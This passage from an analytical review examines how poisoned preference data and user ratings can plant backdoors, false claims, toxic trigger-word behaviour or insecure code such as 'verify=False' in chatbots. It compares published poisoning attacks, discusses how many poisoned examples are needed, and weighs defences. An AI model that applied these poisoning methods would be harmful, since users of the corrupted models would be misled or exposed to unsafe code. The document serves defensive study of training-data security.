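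Other studies of preference-data poisoning gave the attacker different powers. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), originally titled *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only flip rankings. Their method, RankPoison, chose which rankings to flip and made models write longer answers, which take more computation to produce, without harming their safety training. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues assumed a privileged attacker who could write whole preference pairs, and made a model write more favourably about a chosen entity. Fu, Sharma and colleagues also assumed full access in *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models in eight scenarios and found that larger models were not inherently more resistant.

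### An earlier attack by ordinary users

The 2025 version of *LLM Hypnosis* says that the earlier attacks it reviews all rely on privileged access. This is doubtful for Rando and Tramèr's attack, because their annotator differs from an ordinary user mainly in being paid. Rando and Tramèr also warned that the danger might grow if developers automatically used feedback from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted people.

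*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which the paper does not cite, is a stronger counterexample. It describes attackers who are ordinary users and control only their prompts. They don't write or rate replies.

Chen and colleagues' attack relies on companies reusing customers' prompts in reinforcement learning. Reward models mistakenly give some toxic answers high scores. The researchers looked for prompts that led to such answers and contained the same trigger word, such as a politician's name. Training on these prompts rewards the language model for toxic answers when that word appears.

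They found these prompts in two ways. In the selection method, they ran existing prompts through GPT-2, a small public model, and kept those whose answers were both toxic and highly scored by a stand-in reward model. In the generation method, they put a toxic sentence into the prompt, because language models tend to repeat text they have just seen. The coin-flip prompt works similarly, in that the attacker supplies the words and the model turns them into its own reply.

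The paper's main result is that, with only 1% of the prompts poisoned, a model's answers were between 26.5% and 226.9% more toxic with the trigger word than without it. The higher figure comes from the generation method on a Llama 2 model, which had a toxicity score of 0.254 with the trigger and 0.078 without it.

However, the effect did not grow steadily with the share of prompts poisoned. The same method produced a gap of only 36% when 5% of prompts were poisoned, and 56% when half were. On the smallest model (125 million parameters), random prompts containing the trigger raised toxicity about as much as the generated ones in one of two datasets. The attack did clearly better than random prompts on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the effect is probably real, but much of the 227% may be due to chance.

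Chen and colleagues estimated that 2 to 10 users could supply 1% of the prompts. They based this on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose users contributed about 38 prompts each to a training set of thousands. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, supplying 1% of the prompts would take far more people. They used off-the-shelf classifiers of toxicity, hate speech or sentiment as reward models, and acknowledge that one better at spotting toxicity would weaken the attack.

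LLM Hypnosis was new in using ordinary ratings to plant a particular claim or line of code that can appear without any trigger. It was not the first attack to work without privileged access.

| Attack | Controls prompts? | Writes replies? | Controls ratings? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Yes | No | Yes | A secret word unlocks harmful answers, at about 5% poison |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Longer answers |
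| *Best-of-Venom* | Yes | Yes | Yes | More favourable answers about a chosen entity |
| *PoisonBench* | Yes | Yes | Yes | The effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | More toxic answers near a trigger word, at 1% poison |
| *LLM Hypnosis*, 2026 version | Yes | No | Yes | The model picks a false claim 65% of the time in the forced-choice test, at 10% poison |

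### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

One person's ratings are a tiny part of the total for a popular chatbot. This makes the chatbot fairly safe if an attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are poisoned, but offers little protection if it depends on the number of poisoned ratings.

*PoisonBench* reports a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of the data and the attack's effect, so doubling the share from 1% to 2% adds about as much as doubling it from 5% to 10%. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In their pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The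 pattern held when they fine-tuned a model on example answers and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These findings are compatible. In a dataset of fixed size, doubling the poisoned share also doubles the number of poisoned examples, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Souly and colleagues point out that PoisonBench and other earlier studies of post-training did not examine how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The LLM Hypnosis news experiment did vary the mixture, and ordinary feedback weakened the attack much less than the drop in the poisoned share would suggest.

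Still, Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and their attacker wrote the poisoned text. Rando and Tramèr found that two training passes over data with 3% poison planted a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes involved more poisoned examples in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. But a second pass only repeats the same examples, which may teach a model less than new ones would.

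Theory seems at first to suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues analyze how many examples an attacker needs to impose a complete target policy, meaning how the model replies to every prompt. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarize the result as showing that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

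Yang and colleagues study an attacker who flips existing labels in a simplified, log-linear form of DPO. In that model, each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed vector whose length is at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

K ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. Here g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from that target. As in the KTO loss, β is a setting chosen by the developer. Lowering it would weaken each flip, but it would also weaken each honest example.

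Both findings could be true under the formula, which simplifies training. More honest feedback about wags would strengthen the pull away from the false claim, so the attacker would need more votes. Feedback on an unrelated subject would exert the same pull whether or not the model had learned the false claim, so it would add nothing to g† or to the number of votes the attacker needs.

### Would a reward model weaken the attack?

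KTO and DPO train the chatbot directly on ratings. Methods that use a separate reward model add a second stage of training, and the evidence suggests that much of the poison does not survive both stages.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used backdoors in Llama and Qwen models to compare poisoning DPO data with poisoning reward-model data. Poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs made the trigger work every time, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on the final chatbot. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues also found DPO more vulnerable than reinforcement learning with a reward model, in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* The theory is less decisive, because the proportional growth that Yang and colleagues describe does not distinguish between the two methods.

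The weak DPO result in LLM Hypnosis is consistent with this ranking because the wag test is harder than a backdoor test. A backdoor test includes the same trigger as the poisoned training prompts, but the wag test leaves out the coin flip, so the model must apply what it learned in a different context.

Sanderson and colleagues also found that a reward model can fail to protect against poisoning if an attacker also poisons the supervised fine-tuning stage, in which the model learns from example answers. When they poisoned only that stage, clean preference tuning suppressed the backdoor almost completely. When they poisoned the reward model's data as well, the backdoor came back in all but the smallest model. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, and the earlier poisoning had taught it to write harmful replies.

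For the same reason, planting the false claim about wags would probably fail in a system with a reward model, since the chatbot would almost never make that claim in answer to a plain question. Insecure code is more worrying because programming requests are common in training, and a poisoned reward model could reinforce `verify=False` in a model that already uses it now and then.

Deployed systems also combine several reward signals, as Meta's did, so user ratings would be only part of the reward. Sanderson and colleagues note that rule-based rewards, such as those for correct maths answers, use no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. For code, though, the rule has to detect the flaw. A test that checks only whether a program runs would pass one with `verify=False`, while a security scanner could penalize it.

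A reward model is only a partial defence. The attack by Chen and colleagues needed no votes because it exploited the reward model's own mistakes.

### Which defences could interrupt the attack?

*LLM Hypnosis* does not test any defences, so the case for the measures below comes from experiments on other attacks or from reasoning about how this attack works.

A company could start by filtering out suspicious examples before training. The wag attack leaves an obvious sign, because the reply repeats a sentence from the prompt almost word for word. The company could discard ratings of such replies or give them less weight. This would also discard or discount some honest feedback, since people often ask a chatbot to proofread a text or find a quotation, and those replies repeat the prompt too. Filtering for harmful content would help much less, because a sentence about an animal that eats apples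 looks harmless, and Rando and Tramèr note that safety training data contain harmful prompts anyway.

Limiting the number of ratings counted from each account would reduce the repetition the attack relies on. If a company counted at most ten ratings from each person in a training round, the attacker in the standard run would contribute ten poisoned examples instead of 200. However, the company would lose some feedback from its most active honest raters. It would also have to know which ratings came from the same person, so Anthropic would have to apply the limit before it separates feedback from users' identities. A limit would do less against a group, or against one person with many accounts, but it would at least make the attack harder.

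Another option is to involve a second person. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the replies, although they did not test this. For user feedback, a reviewer could see the upvoted reply next to the plain question, without the coin-flip instruction, and veto the reply if it was false. The reviewer would probably catch the false claims about the wag, but might miss a false unemployment figure or an insecure setting without knowing the subject. Paying experts to review every thumbs-up would defeat the purpose of collecting free feedback. Reviewing only the ratings that a filter had flagged would be cheaper.

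Robust aggregation combines ratings so as to limit a small group's influence, for instance by taking the majority view. It works best when many people have rated the same thing, but only the attacker has rated the wag. A company could ignore feedback on a claim until several independent users had rated it, but it would learn little about rare subjects, where models often need the most correction. Yang and colleagues offer mathematical guarantees that an attack cannot succeed by flipping a given number of labels. So far these guarantees cover a simplified form of DPO and changes to existing labels, whereas a chatbot user adds new ratings.

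If the company uses a reward model, it could also train the chatbot on prompts that do not come from rated conversations. The attack by Rando and Tramèr assumes that the reward model and the chatbot are trained on the same prompts. Using separate prompts would keep the coin-flip prompt out of the chatbot's training. But the company would need a second collection of prompts, and its reward model might judge replies to unfamiliar prompts less accurately. This separation is impossible with KTO and DPO, because they train the chatbot on the rated replies themselves.

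Further training on clean data is the defense with the best experimental support. Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened a backdoor from pretraining, and Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference tuning nearly eliminated the effects of earlier poison. But the backdoor returned after a second round of poisoning, which shows that clean training had only suppressed it. User feedback also tends to enter late in training, so a company might have to add another stage afterward, which would take computing time and could undo some of what honest users had taught the model.

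The last chance to catch the poisoning is a check before release. General benchmarks are unlikely to help, since the LLM Hypnosis attack barely changed the model's TinyMMLU score. Likewise, the reward models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned stayed about as accurate as before on prompts without the trigger, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. A more targeted check could start with subjects that had received an unusual concentration of ratings. The company could ask the old and new models plain questions about those subjects and have a person review the answers that changed.

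Such a check is more likely to catch this attack than a backdoor, because the tester does not need to guess a secret word. The tester would have to ask each question several times, though. If a poisoned model gave the false claim in 11% of its open-ended answers, as the poster for LLM Hypnosis reports for invented things, a single answer would usually not contain it. Twenty answers to the same question would include it at least once about 90% of the time.
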